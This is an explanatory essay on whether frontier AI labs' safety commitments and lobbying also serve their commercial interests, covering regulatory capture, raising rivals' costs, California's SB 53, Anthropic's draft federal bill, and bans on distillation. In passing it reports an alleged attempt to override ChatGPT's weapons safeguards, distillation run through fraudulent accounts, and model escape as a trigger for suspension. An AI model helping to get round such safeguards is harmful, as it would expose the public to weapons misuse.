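# How AI safety commitments can serve the companies that make them

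## What it means for a safety commitment to pay

A safety commitment is a policy that an artificial intelligence (AI) company adopts, or asks governments to impose, with safety or security as the stated reason. For example, companies promise to test new models for dangerous abilities or to guard a model's files against theft, and they sometimes ask governments to require the same precautions of everyone. The companies discussed here are frontier labs, which train models at or near the highest level of capability. Two of the best known are Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, and OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT.

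Some of these commitments also bring in money. In the prospectus for its planned share sale, Anthropic called trustworthy AI a collective responsibility and added that "the market will reward it" (Wang and Soni, 2026, *Anthropic warns AI may pose 'existential risks to humanity' in IPO filing*). It also warned investors there that the returns on safety spending are unclear. *Safer AI through more powerful models?*, in The Business Times, highlighted another argument from the prospectus, that Anthropic must make AI more powerful to make it safer. That may well be true, but a company with no interest in safety would also like investors to believe it.

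If a policy both protects the public and earns money, a company that cared only about safety and one that cared only about profit could publish the same text. Neither the money the policy earns nor the company's statements about safety prove why the company adopted it.

A company's motives for adopting a policy also don't show whether the policy is good, because a company can back an excellent rule out of greed or a terrible one in good faith. In *Market Concentration Implications of Foundation Models*, Vipra and Korinek (2023) separated intentions from effects when they discussed proposals by OpenAI researchers, including limits on the use of large amounts of computing power. They wrote that such rules are easier for established companies to meet "no matter what the intentions are". Someone who thinks the researchers were entirely sincere can accept this claim, because it is about the rules'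 effects.

### Three ways to commit

A company can simply bind itself, whatever its rivals do. This is a unilateral commitment, and the company carries the whole cost.

A company can instead make a conditional commitment, which binds it only while rivals behave in a stated way. The obvious candidate is pacing, which means deliberately slowing the growth of AI capabilities so that safety work can keep up. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026), concluded from the October prospectus that Anthropic would accept embedded evaluators unilaterally but would not adopt pacing unless the rest of the industry did too. A conditional promise requires little of the company until the condition holds, and if it never holds, the public gets no benefit.

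The company can instead ask governments to impose a rule on everybody. According to Vipra and Korinek, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, worried in 2023 that other developers might not match OpenAI's safety standards and argued that regulation should impose them. Anthropic and OpenAI have both proposed that US federal agencies learn to assess any powerful AI system quickly, according to *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025).

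A company that asks for regulation may have an innocent reason, even though companies usually complain about rules. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (2025) models two developers, one who builds a general model and one who adapts it for a particular use. Each chooses how much to invest in safety, and they share the profit. The paper proves that in some versions of this game, a legal minimum on safety makes the product safer and leaves both developers better off. Each was willing to invest more if the other did, but neither could guarantee its own investment without the law. Rational developers in that position would seek regulation.

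The proof shows only that such cases exist. In the same model, if a weak minimum safety standard applies only to the second developer, the first may cut its own safety investment, making the product less safe than it would have been with no rule. A company could therefore ask for a rule in good faith and profit from it, even though the rule makes the product less safe.

### A ledger for commitments

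Whether a commitment pays is a matter of adding up four entries:

Private benefit = (gain from customers, staff and investors) + (gain from rivals' losses) − (direct cost) − (revenue forgone)

The first entry covers buyers who prefer a lab they trust, researchers who would rather work there, and investors who see a lower risk of disaster. The second covers whatever the lab gains when a policy hinders its competitors. Direct cost is the staff and computing power that the commitment uses. Outsiders rarely see that figure. Anthropic said that safety accounted for roughly 6% of its research computing in one sample week in July 2026, but Wang and Soni noted that the prospectus gave no total for spending on safety research. Revenue forgone is what the lab would have earned from a model that it delayed, restricted or never sold.

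The public benefit of a safety policy is counted separately from the company's. It is the harm the policy prevents, minus the burden on everyone else, such as higher prices or delays to useful products. It can be larger or smaller than the company's benefit. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) points out that safety research has large spillovers. Much of the benefit goes to people and companies who did not pay for it, so labs will tend to do too little of it. By contrast, a lab that wins a customer from a rival gains a lot, but the move by itself is worth nothing to the public.

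That leaves four possible combinations, and older industries provide an example of each.

- Good for the public and good for the company: American drug companies must prove that a new medicine is safe and effective. The economist Sam Peltzman, whose argument Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022) summarises, allowed that such rules may improve health on balance, and added that large established firms can carry the expense far better than small innovators.
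- Good for the public and bad for the company: thalidomide, a drug that caused deaths and birth defects, came off the market. Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026), in *Big AI’s Regulatory Capture*, describe the disaster as a turning point for drug regulation. The makers lost a product.
- Bad for the public and good for the company: the United States limited oil imports in the name of national defence. George Stigler (1971), in *The theory of economic regulation*, put the cost to buyers of petroleum products at $5 billion or more a year.
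- Bad for the public and bad for the company: cars had to carry catalytic converters, which work only with unleaded petrol. Unleaded cost more, so thrifty drivers bought leaded and wrecked the converters. Bruce Yandle (1983), in *Bootleggers and Baptists*, argued that even slight changes to engines would have left the air cleaner.

"Bad" in the converter case means worse than another available policy. That is a harder test for a policy to pass than being better than nothing. Arguments about AI rules often mix up the two tests. One side compares a proposed law with no law and the other compares it with the law they would have written, so both can be right.

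### How a frontier lab earns money

Training a frontier model is expensive and happens before the first sale, while running it costs comparatively little per question. Vipra and Korinek therefore describe a market with large economies of scale, in which a lab's average cost falls as it sells more and a newcomer must grow very large before it can match the leader's prices.

Labs mainly charge for access by use, measured in tokens (the small pieces of text, code or image that a model reads and writes), or by monthly subscription. Anthropic earned nearly $4.6 billion in revenue in 2025, about $3.8 billion of it from customers who paid by use and $789 million from subscriptions, according to Reuters' *Anthropic IPO prospectus lays bare deep dependence on Big Tech partners* (2026). OpenAI got most of its revenue from ChatGPT subscriptions, at least in late 2024, according to Silicon UK's *Anthropic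 'Reaches $3bn' AI Revenue Rate, Spurred By Business* (2025). Labs' largest expense is computing power. Anthropic spent $8.95 billion on computing and infrastructure in the first half of 2026, which was 55% of its revenue, down from 201% a year earlier, according to The Indian Express' *What Anthropic’s IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues* (2026).

A lead of a few months matters a great deal because a customer who pays by the token can take the next job elsewhere. Anthropic told investors that new models drive usage, and therefore revenue, and that frequent releases are part of staying at the frontier. Its revenue more than doubled between the first and second quarters of 2026, to $11.6 billion, according to figures in Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books on what it costs* (2026). In the third quarter it grew by less than 50%. Mowshowitz attributed the slowdown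 mainly to a period when Anthropic's models were weaker relative to OpenAI's and others', though he notes that some people blame the season.

Customers won early also tend to spend more later. The Indian Express explains a figure from the prospectus as meaning that a group of customers who spent $100 on Claude a year earlier were now spending about $900. That growth rate is unlikely to last, but while it does, a customer lost today would have been spending much more a year from now. Cheaper models add to the pressure to keep customers. One chief executive told Axios (*Anthropic faces AI spending backlash before IPO*, 2026) that the risk of businesses switching to them was "existential".

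Some invented numbers illustrate this. Suppose a lab earns $12 billion a quarter and promises a month of extra tests before each release. The tests cost $50 million, and impatient customers leave, which reduces the quarter's revenue by 3%, or $360 million. (This slightly overstates the loss, since the lab no longer pays to serve them.) The promise pays only if trust, recruitment and investment bring in more than $410 million. Now suppose a law requires the same tests from every lab. Rivals' models are delayed too, so fewer customers have a better alternative, and the lost revenue might fall to 0.5%, or $60 million. The benefits then need to exceed only $110 million. Under the law, a lab can afford the same tests, with roughly the same protection from its models, even if it could not afford to promise them alone. This is one reason to expect labs, whether sincere or cynical, to ask for common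 rules more readily than they bind themselves.

### Regulatory capture

The cynical reading has a long history in economics. Regulatory capture means steering public rules toward the interests of an industry, or of some companies in it, at the public's expense. Economists trace the modern theory to Stigler's 1971 article, though he never used the phrase in it. He argued that an industry, as a rule, acquires its regulation and that the rules then work mainly for its benefit.

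Stigler treated regulation as a product that industries get from politicians in exchange for votes and resources. He named four things that an industry might want from the state: cash subsidies, control over the entry of new rivals, measures against substitute products (or in favour of complementary ones), and price-fixing. Cash is usually not the best of these, because new rivals enter the industry to share it, whereas a barrier to entry keeps them out. Stigler noted that the Civil Aeronautics Board, which regulated American airlines, had not allowed any new trunk line since its creation in 1938.

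The public puts up with this because each person loses too little to fight. A rule that costs every household a few dollars may be worth millions to a handful of firms, so the firms hire lobbyists while the households never hear of it. The theory therefore predicts that industries with political power will try to control the entry of new competitors, and that concentrated industries will put more into the effort because their few members can organise easily. It does not predict that the biggest firm always wins, since small firms have more influence in politics than in the market. Under the oil import quotas, the smallest refiners received quotas equal to 11.4% of their daily input, and the largest received 3.8%.

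Stigler's best test concerned the weight limits that 48 American states set for trucks in the early 1930s. Railways competed with trucks mostly on short routes, so he expected stricter limits where rail journeys were short, and he found them. But Carrigan and Coglianese, in *George J. Stigler, “The Theory of Economic Regulation”*, report that a regulator who cared only about the public might have set the same limits, because thinly populated states have longer rail journeys and heavy trucks endanger fewer people there. They add that Stigler assumed a conflict between private and public interest but never established one. His theory also fitted later events badly. The United States deregulated airlines and trucking within a decade, and it passed environmental and consumer laws that industry had opposed.

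### Bootleggers and Baptists

Yandle, a government economist, at first thought regulators wasted money because nobody had taught them economics. When he began reviewing proposed rules in 1976, he found that many regulators knew quite a bit of economics, and that industry representatives sometimes feared he would get rid of costly rules. He explained this using laws that close bars and liquor stores on Sundays. Baptists campaign for these laws because they think drinking is wrong. Bootleggers, who sell alcohol illegally, like them because their legal competition shuts for the day.

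Yandle's later essay *Bootleggers and Baptists in Retrospect* states the idea as a prediction that social regulation lasts when both kinds of group demand it. The moral campaigners give politicians a respectable reason to act, and the profiteers help to pay for the politics. Neither group is enough on its own. This explains, as Stigler's theory did not, why the public-spirited argument matters at all if private interests are behind the law.

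The bootleggers-and-Baptists theory doesn't require anyone to lie, since the Baptists believe what they preach and the bootleggers need not preach at all. The R Street Institute, a think tank wary of AI regulation, applies the theory to AI and grants that many safety advocates are undoubtedly sincere. It also allows that people in an industry may share the advocates' worries. AI fits the original theory less well because the theory treats the two groups as distinct, and a frontier lab can belong to both. It can have researchers who fear the technology, a sales team that gains from a rule, and a chief executive who meets with both.

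An outsider can apply the theory by checking a rule's details. Yandle observed that bootleggers would back a ban on Sunday sales but not a ban on Sunday drinking, which is what a Baptist might really want. His favourite modern case is a 1977 American clean-air law that required costly scrubbers (devices that clean a chimney's smoke) at every new coal-fired power plant, even one that burned clean coal. Producers of dirty eastern coal and most environmental groups celebrated. A limit on smoke would have let plants switch to cleaner western coal instead. Yandle's other warning signs include exemptions for existing firms and stricter standards for new ones. An outsider can tell from these signs who stands to gain from a rule, but not whether the people who proposed it had that gain in mind.

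Another reason to be careful with the cynical reading is that capture in AI seems to push against regulation more often than for it. Birhane and colleagues coded 100 news articles and found 249 instances of capture mechanisms. The most common arguments alongside them were that regulation stifles innovation, that it is red tape, and that it goes against the national interest. The 17 experts interviewed for *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* worried mainly about capture that leads to no regulation, weak regulation, or rules that favour some goals too heavily over others. A sample of news stories can't show how common capture is, and Birhane and colleagues don't claim it can. Still, if AI companies usually profit from politics by keeping rules away, a lab that asks for a strict rule is doing something less usual, and the wording of that rule deserves a close reading before anyone judges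 the lab's motives.

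## Safety rules that cost rivals more

A company can profit from a strict rule that it has to obey itself if obeying costs its rivals enough more than it costs the company. Economists call this raising rivals' costs. People who accuse an AI lab of asking for regulation out of greed usually have something like this in mind, and the idea is precise enough to check with arithmetic.

Salop and Scheffman (1983), in *Raising Rivals' Costs*, compared the strategy with predatory pricing, in which a large firm sells below cost until its rival gives up, then raises its prices. The large firm sells more than its rival, so it loses money faster, and it gains only a chance of higher profits later. A rival who understands this may not believe that the large firm will keep selling below cost.

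A firm that raises a rival's costs can benefit without waiting for the rival to go out of business. The rival sells less at any given price, and as soon as it cuts back, the firm can charge more or sell more. The firm doesn't need large cash reserves either, because its own costs may hardly change. Salop and Scheffman mention a compulsory product standard that shuts rivals out and costs the dominant firm almost nothing. Such moves are often hard to reverse, which makes them more credible than a price cut the firm could end at any time.

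Their formal model has one dominant firm and a fringe of small firms that take the market price as given. The dominant firm serves the demand the fringe doesn't meet. When a rule raises the fringe's cost of supplying one more unit, the fringe supplies less, and the dominant firm could sell its old quantity at a higher price. It gains if the rule raises that price by more than it raises the firm's own average cost. The gain is bigger when buyers have few alternatives, because they then accept a larger price rise.

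Raising rivals' costs has few other effects that hold in general. *Cost-Raising Strategies* (1986), by the same two economists, shows that the price can even fall, and that the rivals' profits sometimes rise along with the leader's. It suggests that "collusive" could be a better word than "predatory" for a case like that. Total welfare can rise or fall, so showing that a rule raises rivals' costs isn't enough to show that it does harm.

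### Two labs and one rule

Frontier AI has several large companies rather than one dominant company and many small ones, so another textbook model fits it better. Suppose two labs sell the same service, which costs each of them 10 per unit to supply. Each lab chooses how much to sell, and the price settles at 100 minus their total output.

Call the leader's output q₁ and its unit cost c₁, and the rival's q₂ and c₂. The leader's profit is (100 − q₁ − q₂ − c₁) × q₁. For any given q₂, its best choice is q₁ = (100 − q₂ − c₁)/2, and the rival reasons the same way. Solving the two equations together gives:

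q₁ = (100 − 2c₁ + c₂)/3

At that point the leader's margin on each unit (price minus cost) also equals q₁, so its profit is q₁ squared. When both labs have a cost of 10 per unit, each sells 30 units at a price of 40 and earns 900.

If a safety rule adds 4 to the leader's unit cost and 16 to the rival's, the leader earns about 1,067 and the rival about 427. The leader earns about 167 more than it would without the rule, because the price rises by 6.67 and the leader's unit cost rises by only 4.

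More generally, if the rule adds *a* to the leader's unit cost and *b* to the rival's, the leader's output changes by (*b* − 2*a*)/3 under the formula above. The leader therefore gains only if the rival's unit cost rises by more than twice as much as its own. If the rival's rises by only 1.5 times as much, the leader loses.

| Added to leader's unit cost | Added to rival's unit cost | Leader earns | Rival earns | Price |
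|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 900 | 900 | 40.00 |
| 4 | 16 | 1,067 | 427 | 46.67 |
| 4 | 8 | 900 | 676 | 44.00 |
| 4 | 4 | 822 | 822 | 42.67 |

The condition is easier to meet when there are more labs in the market. With two equal rivals, the leader gains only if each rival's unit cost rises more than 1.5 times as much as the leader's. With four, the ratio has to be more than 1.25. It always has to be above 1, so if every lab's unit cost rises equally and none leaves the market, they all lose.

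The leader's gain doesn't determine whether the rule is good. In the lopsided case, buyers lose about 378, measured as the drop in what the service is worth to them beyond what they pay. After adding the rival's loss and subtracting the leader's gain, the total loss is about 684. The rule is worth having if it prevents accidents that would cost more than that, even though it enriches the leader.

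### Keeping a newcomer out

Much of the work that AI safety laws require is closer to a fixed cost than to the variable cost assumed so far, which grows with every unit sold. A lab has to write a safety framework and pay evaluators whether it has a thousand customers or a hundred million. A fixed cost doesn't change how much a lab already in the market wants to sell, so it can help the leader only by pushing rivals out or keeping new ones from entering.

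Suppose a third lab can enter the original market for a one-off cost of 300. With three labs, each earns about 506 before entry costs. The newcomer would make a profit of about 206 after paying to enter, so it enters, and each incumbent's profit drops from 900 to about 506.

Then a law makes every lab spend 250 on compliance. The newcomer now needs 550 to break even but would earn only 506, so it stays away. Each incumbent earns 900 − 250 = 650, about 144 more than without the law, even though it pays the same compliance cost the newcomer would have paid. Buyers pay 40 per unit instead of 32.50.

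This works only if compliance costs between about 206 and 394. Below that range, the newcomer enters anyway, and the incumbents pay for compliance on top of facing a new competitor. Above it, the law costs each incumbent more than the newcomer would have. The plan also backfires badly if the law exempts newcomers. The third lab then enters without paying for compliance, and each incumbent is left with 506 − 250, or about 256, so a lab that wanted a law to keep startups out would not want it to exempt them.

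### Evidence from older safety rules

American workplace and pollution rules of the 1970s give some idea of how often this happens. In *Predation through Regulation*, Bartel and Thomas (1985) studied manufacturing industries from 1974 to 1978. For each industry, they measured the burden of Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) rules by fines for unsafe workplaces, and the burden of Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) rules by spending on pollution control. They then estimated whether the same burden affected wages and profits differently in industries with larger plants, more union members, or more of their workers in the North and Midwest.

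Heavier regulation went with lower wages and profits in industries made up of small, non-union plants in the South and West. Union membership made the biggest difference to profits. At the average level of OSHA fines, moving from the least to the most unionised industry added 12.8% to the return on assets, and moving from the least to the most northern industry added 8.7%.

Size mattered less for profits than the theory suggests. The advantage of larger plants ran out at about 200 workers. With union membership and location held at their averages, regulation lowered profits at every plant size the study reports, so bigger plants lost less but didn't gain. But wages rose in industries with large plants, and Bartel and Thomas suggest that workers may have taken most of the windfall.

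The data cover industries rather than individual companies, and Bartel and Thomas call their own profit figures inferior. Bartel and Thomas did not test whether the rules' health benefits exceeded their costs, and they admit that this leaves the charge of predation incomplete. Their regressions also do not show that the companies that gained had asked for the rules.

They attribute the union effect to the higher safety standards that unionised plants tended to have before the government stepped in, which meant the rules mostly forced other plants to catch up. A lab that already runs expensive safety tests would be in a similar position if the law began to require them. Small plants suffered partly because OSHA inspected them more intensively per worker, at least until about 1978. Recent AI laws, by contrast, exempt small developers.

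### California's SB 53 and the harm to startups

In September 2025, Anthropic endorsed SB 53, a California bill on frontier AI that has since become law. It requires large developers to publish safety frameworks, report serious incidents within 15 days and protect whistleblowers. Anthropic (2025) wrote that these duties would "formalize practices" that it and many other labs already followed, and it named Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Microsoft as having adopted similar approaches. It also argued that without a law, labs might cut back on safety and disclosure to compete.

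OpenAI, by contrast, warned lawmakers that SB 53 might become the "CEQA of AI innovation" (Albergotti, 2025, *How California's AI safety proposal could pose more risks*). CEQA is a 1970 environmental law that looked simple at first but later tied up construction in long legal battles. OpenAI already published a safety framework, so SB 53 probably wouldn't have cost it much at first. It objected to what the law could become. That worry is reasonable, but a company that simply wanted to avoid regulation would say the same thing.

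A month later, David Sacks, then the White House's lead adviser on AI, accused Anthropic of pursuing "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" (Pietsch, 2025, *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*). He was responding to a post by Jack Clark, one of the company's founders. Sacks also said Anthropic was mainly responsible for a frenzy of state regulation that was damaging startups.

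The thresholds in these laws are the best evidence against the claim about startups. SB 53 covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ floating-point operations (basic arithmetic steps), and according to *Anthropic Backs California's AI Safety Bill SB 53, Breaking with Tech Opposition*, it applies only to labs with more than $500 million in revenue. New York's similar law, the RAISE Act, takes effect in January 2027 and also sets its threshold at $500 million a year, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). Anthropic praised SB 53's exemption for smaller companies, and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, told KQED that the company did not want to stifle competition "or even just be accused of stifling competition". In the fixed-cost example, an exemption like this leaves the incumbents with 256 each instead of 650.

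Clark's own record is also hard to reconcile with the charge. Earlier in 2025 he had criticised the RAISE Act, saying its large fines for minor violations could threaten smaller companies. He preferred a single national rule, and wanted state bills to cover only transparency. The bill's author called parts of this misleading and complained that lobbyists were portraying the bill as a burden on startups. Within a few months, different politicians accused Anthropic of exaggerating the harm regulation does to small companies and of causing that harm.

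Startups could still suffer indirectly. Many of them buy access to frontier models, and a law that raises the labs' costs may raise the price. A startup that grows quickly will eventually cross the law's threshold. States could also lower their thresholds later, or each write slightly different rules. But these side effects would follow from the law even if Anthropic had kept quiet, and they don't explain why it would want to harm companies that might be its customers.

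The theory fits better if the targets are other large labs. If Anthropic already does what SB 53 requires, its extra cost is close to zero, and any covered rival that does less will have to spend more. That easily meets the condition from the two-lab example. But the amounts are small. The fine for a first violation of the RAISE Act is up to $1 million, according to The Paypers, and Anthropic took in about that much every 11 minutes in the second quarter of 2026. Paperwork on that scale could meet the condition and still make no visible difference to who wins customers.

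Sacks later sharpened the charge. In a September 2026 post that Townhall's *David Sacks Just Called Big AI's Bluff* (2026) reprinted, he called Anthropic and OpenAI a duopoly and told them to stop pretending they needed outside evaluators to police "competitors who aren't even at the frontier". This version concerns companies that trail the leaders but are too big for an exemption, rather than tiny startups.

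The claim that safety rules cost rivals more has some support in the rules that Anthropic now proposes. In its Advanced AI Framework, published in June, Anthropic (2026) recommended covering developers that train models with more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of California's figure, and that either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research and development. Cesar Fernandez, who runs Anthropic's state and local lobbying, told WIRED that it was hard to imagine a startup reaching $500 million in annual revenue. But a well-funded newcomer could still meet the spending test before it has sold anything.

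An evaluation programme costing, say, $20 million a year would take only 2% of a billion-dollar research budget. A long wait for approval would hurt much more. In August 2026 Sacks called an AI regulator "a DMV for AI", after the American offices that issue driving licences, and predicted long queues of models awaiting approval, according to Fortune (2026). Such delays would also badly hurt Anthropic and OpenAI, since both depend on frequent releases. Whether they gained overall would depend on whose models waited longest. The lower threshold also has a safety rationale, because the computing power needed to train a dangerous model may fall over time.

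### Why weak rules are an easier prize

In the two-lab example, suppose the labs instead persuade the government to drop a rule, and each one's unit cost falls from 10 to 6. Each lab then earns about 982 instead of 900. The leader gains less than the 167 it got from the lopsided rule, but it doesn't need its rival's costs to rise more than twice as much as its own. The rival also gains, so the two can lobby together. The rival would have fought hard against the lopsided rule, which lowered its profit by 473.

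This makes lobbying for weak rules a serious alternative explanation whenever a lab gets involved in politics. Most of the experts Wei and colleagues interviewed in early 2024 for *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* expected companies to lobby for weak rules. In the 17 interviews, only three experts discussed companies using policy to affect competition. One of them thought that regulatory barriers to entry didn't apply when a single training run cost a billion dollars, because that price already kept newcomers out.

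Another interviewee said that labs weren't yet trying to build such barriers because they hadn't turned their products into businesses. That was a fair point in 2024, but Anthropic's revenue has since grown too much for it to hold. A former congressional staffer described a motive that fits the present. A large company may want its existing practices written into law so that it avoids new spending while its competitors have to reach its level. Wei and colleagues interviewed nobody who worked for a general-purpose AI developer at the time, so the study records how informed outsiders saw the companies. Most of these outsiders did not think that industry had gained control of American AI policy.

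Birhane and colleagues counted 249 instances of capture in 100 news articles, but their count is of limited help in studying companies that seek strict rules to burden competitors. Their list of 27 mechanisms has no separate entry for this, so a coder would have had to file such a case under something broader, such as lobbying. Coders also often disagreed. Before discussing their differences, the two people reading each article chose exactly the same mechanisms for only 21 of the 100 articles and had none in common for 35. The results also depended heavily on how the researchers picked articles. Coders found lobbying in 40% of the 25 articles that the researchers had collected themselves and in 3% of the 75 from Reuters.

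Wei and colleagues also question whether some complaints about regulatory capture are sincere, especially those from companies that would benefit if a proposed rule failed. A firm that wants no regulation can benefit from claiming that every supporter of regulation is trying to crush competition.

### Anthropic's draft federal bill

In October 2026 Politico published a confidential bill that Anthropic had been showing to members of Congress. The bill would make frontier developers test their models and have outside evaluators review them. It would also let the government stop a dangerous model, but only in narrow circumstances.

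According to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*, the Commerce Department would be the only federal agency that could suspend a model, and it would first have to persuade a federal judge in Washington. The government would have to show a foreseeable and imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people, from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control.

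The bill would also preempt, or override, state and local rules on public disclosure of risks, outside audits and the reporting of critical incidents, according to Business Today's *Anthropic quietly pitches draft bill*. Disclosure and incident reporting are central to SB 53, which Anthropic had endorsed a year before. In May 2025 the company had lobbied Congress to vote against a federal bill that would stop states from regulating AI, angering White House officials, according to Albergotti's *Anthropic emerges as an adversary to Trump's big bill* (2025).

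Supporting preemption can be consistent with Anthropic's June framework, which accepted it if Congress passed a federal law at least as strong as the strongest measures the framework proposed. Critics argue that the draft failed this test. Alex Bores, the New York legislator who wrote the RAISE Act, said so in a post that Mowshowitz's *Leaked Anthropic Draft AI Regulatory Bill Is Unacceptable and Troubling* quotes, and added that the draft was in places weaker than existing state law. Nathan Calvin, an advocate for AI regulation, thought the country would be less safe with the bill than without it. The bill appeared to stop states from suspending a model even to prevent an imminent catastrophe. It also required the judge to consider the harm a suspension would do to the developer, but didn't require the judge to consider the harm of leaving the model running.

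The draft was also weak on evaluators. The framework had suggested that the government explore licensing them and perhaps assign them to labs at random, so that companies couldn't shop around for a lenient one. The draft only required evaluators to register, and it let labs pay them directly as long as the payment didn't depend on the result. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, a think tank, warned that without licensing, evaluators would compete to offer the cheapest and least bothersome audits. He still called the bill pretty reasonable overall and more than other frontier labs had offered, though weaker than the FRONTIER Act, a bill introduced in the House that summer.

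The draft looks much more like the case in which both labs' costs fall than like an attempt to raise rivals' costs. The high bar for blocking a model would protect every large lab, and so would freedom from state rules. Mowshowitz also read the draft this way and concluded that Anthropic's policy team had put the company's business interests ahead of safety.

Bullock suggested another motive. Even someone who takes safety seriously might weaken the government's emergency powers if they didn't trust the president to use them fairly. Anthropic had reason to worry about that, since the Trump administration banned it from the Pentagon in February 2026, and in June the government forced it to suspend its most advanced models for nearly three weeks. A requirement to go to court has the private benefit of protecting Anthropic from a hostile government, but it also serves the public's interest in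 preventing a president from shutting down a company for political reasons.

Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's work with the federal government, replied for the company. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* reproduces his reply at length. Cimino said that the company would revise the preemption language so that states clearly kept a role in areas such as standards for evaluators. He agreed that the bar for blocking a model could not be so high that nobody ever used the power. He also pointed to provisions that went further than before, including one that would let a court stop a lab from using a dangerous model internally, which even Mowshowitz considered a big improvement.

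Cimino defended the thresholds of $1 billion and 50 people by saying that Anthropic had taken them from California law. But that law, SB 53, uses the idea of catastrophic risk to decide what a lab must assess and disclose. Under the draft bill, the government would have to convince a judge that harm on that scale was imminent before it could stop anything. A threshold that is reasonable for disclosure may be far too high for emergency intervention. None of the incidents that leading labs had recently disclosed came near it, according to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), although a judge would have to consider likely harm rather than harm already done.

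Sacks also objected to the draft, saying that its lower threshold for counting a model as frontier could cover much of Silicon Valley and hurt startups, according to the Russian technology site iXBT's *Anthropic перепишет часть законопроекта об ИИ после критики со стороны специалистов* (2026). Critics were thus accusing Anthropic of both raising its rivals' costs and lowering its own with the same bill. Both accusations can be true of different clauses, though the size tests in the framework behind the bill would exempt most startups.

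Cimino gave another reason the bill is soft. Some members of Congress are reluctant to pass any AI law that doesn't also restrain regulation, so preemption may be necessary to get a federal law at all. If that's right, a lab that cared a great deal about safety might have written something similar. Mowshowitz replied that a company circulates a draft to show what it is asking for, and that Anthropic had opened the bargaining with terms he would reject even as a compromise. Still, a company that only wanted weak rules would have had little reason to act as Anthropic did that same summer, when its lobbyists were pressing the states for tougher rules and Fernandez told WIRED that transparency and self-reporting were no longer enough for the most powerful systems.

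## Security grounds for shutting out rivals

A lab can hinder a rival without help from the government by refusing to sell it access to a frontier model. Other companies use these models in their own work. Programmers at a rival lab can use a model to write code, startups build applications on it, and anyone training another model can use its answers as training data. Someone who wants to use a model for a cyberattack needs the same access that a competitor needs, so a single refusal can both prevent misuse and slow a competitor.

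Suppose that in the two-lab example the rival uses the leader's model for some of its work, and that losing access raises the rival's unit cost from 10 to 16 while the leader's stays at 10. The leader then earns 1,024 instead of 900, and the rival earns 676. A safety rule that binds both labs helps the leader only if it raises the rival's cost by more than twice as much as the leader's. Refusing to sell to the rival doesn't raise the leader's own cost, so before subtracting lost sales, the leader gains from any rise in the rival's cost. The refusal is profitable overall if the leader was making less than 124 in profit from selling to the rival.

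This assumes the rival can't buy an equally good model elsewhere. If a third lab sells one at the same price, the rival's costs don't rise, and the leader just loses a customer. One lab's refusal hurts rivals only when its model is clearly the best for the job or when other labs refuse too.

### Why distillation blurs the two reasons

Distillation means training one model on the outputs of another. A developer sends a strong model many questions, keeps the useful answers, and trains its own model to give similar ones. The Straits Times' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* describes a case in which researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University picked about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 model. The researchers translated the answers with a smaller OpenAI model and built 10,750 bilingual examples, which they used to train a model from the Chinese company Alibaba. Distillation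 isn't illegal, and labs routinely distil their own models to make cheaper versions. But OpenAI and Anthropic restrict customers from using the outputs of their models to train competing ones.

A lab also loses little revenue by blocking distillation. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), Anthropic accused three Chinese labs, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of holding over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. MiniMax alone accounted for more than 13 million. Exame's *Anthropic acusa modelos chineses de usar o Claude sem autorização* (2026) gives a price of $50 per million tokens for Anthropic's Fable model. At that price, MiniMax's answers would have cost $1.3 million if each was 2,000 tokens long. The length is a guess, and MiniMax may have faced other prices, but even answers ten times as long would have cost only $13 million, and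 Anthropic spends billions on computing. Since a lab could lose much of its lead by serving a distiller, it has a good reason to block distillation even if it cares nothing about safety.

Anthropic argues that distilled models are unlikely to keep the original's safeguards. This is plausible, because a developer who trains a model only on the original's answers about programming would have to train it separately to refuse to help with a bioweapon. If the developer publishes the model for anyone to download, no government can take it back. Anthropic also warned that foreign labs could pass the copied abilities on to military and surveillance agencies.

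The details of the three campaigns fit both reasons. According to Anthropic, they targeted Claude's most distinctive abilities: coding, using software tools, and working through long tasks with little supervision. Customers pay for these abilities, which would also help a hacker. DeepSeek's accounts also asked for censorship-safe answers to questions about dissidents and party leaders, which has more to do with authoritarian government than with market share. OpenAI made a more alarming allegation about DeepSeek in a memo to Congress that February. The memo described possible attempts to override ChatGPT's protections against helping with chemical and biological weapons, according to FDD's *OpenAI Alleges China's DeepSeek Stole its Intellectual Property* (2026).

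In an April 2026 memo, White House technology adviser Michael Kratsios also gave both commercial and security reasons for opposing distillation. He warned that it lets foreign companies release products that seem comparable at a fraction of the cost, which undermines the American market. According to ASIS International, he added that it lets them deliberately strip out security protocols.

### Anthropic's ownership rule

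Anthropic already refused to sell in certain countries, including China. In September 2025 it extended the ban to organisations controlled from those countries, wherever they operate. Anthropic's *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* (2025) specifies that this includes any organisation more than 50% owned, directly or indirectly, by companies based in an unsupported region. A Chinese group's subsidiary in Singapore therefore lost access, even if it reached Claude through a cloud provider. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic bans companies majority-controlled by China, Russia, Iran, and North Korea*, the Financial Times named ByteDance, Tencent and Alibaba among the groups that might lose access.

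Anthropic's main reason was that Chinese law can force companies to share data or work with intelligence services, whatever their staff would prefer. Subsidiaries could also build applications that end up serving the military. Finally, they could use Claude to improve their own AI through distillation, and then "compete globally" with "trusted technology companies" from America and its allies.

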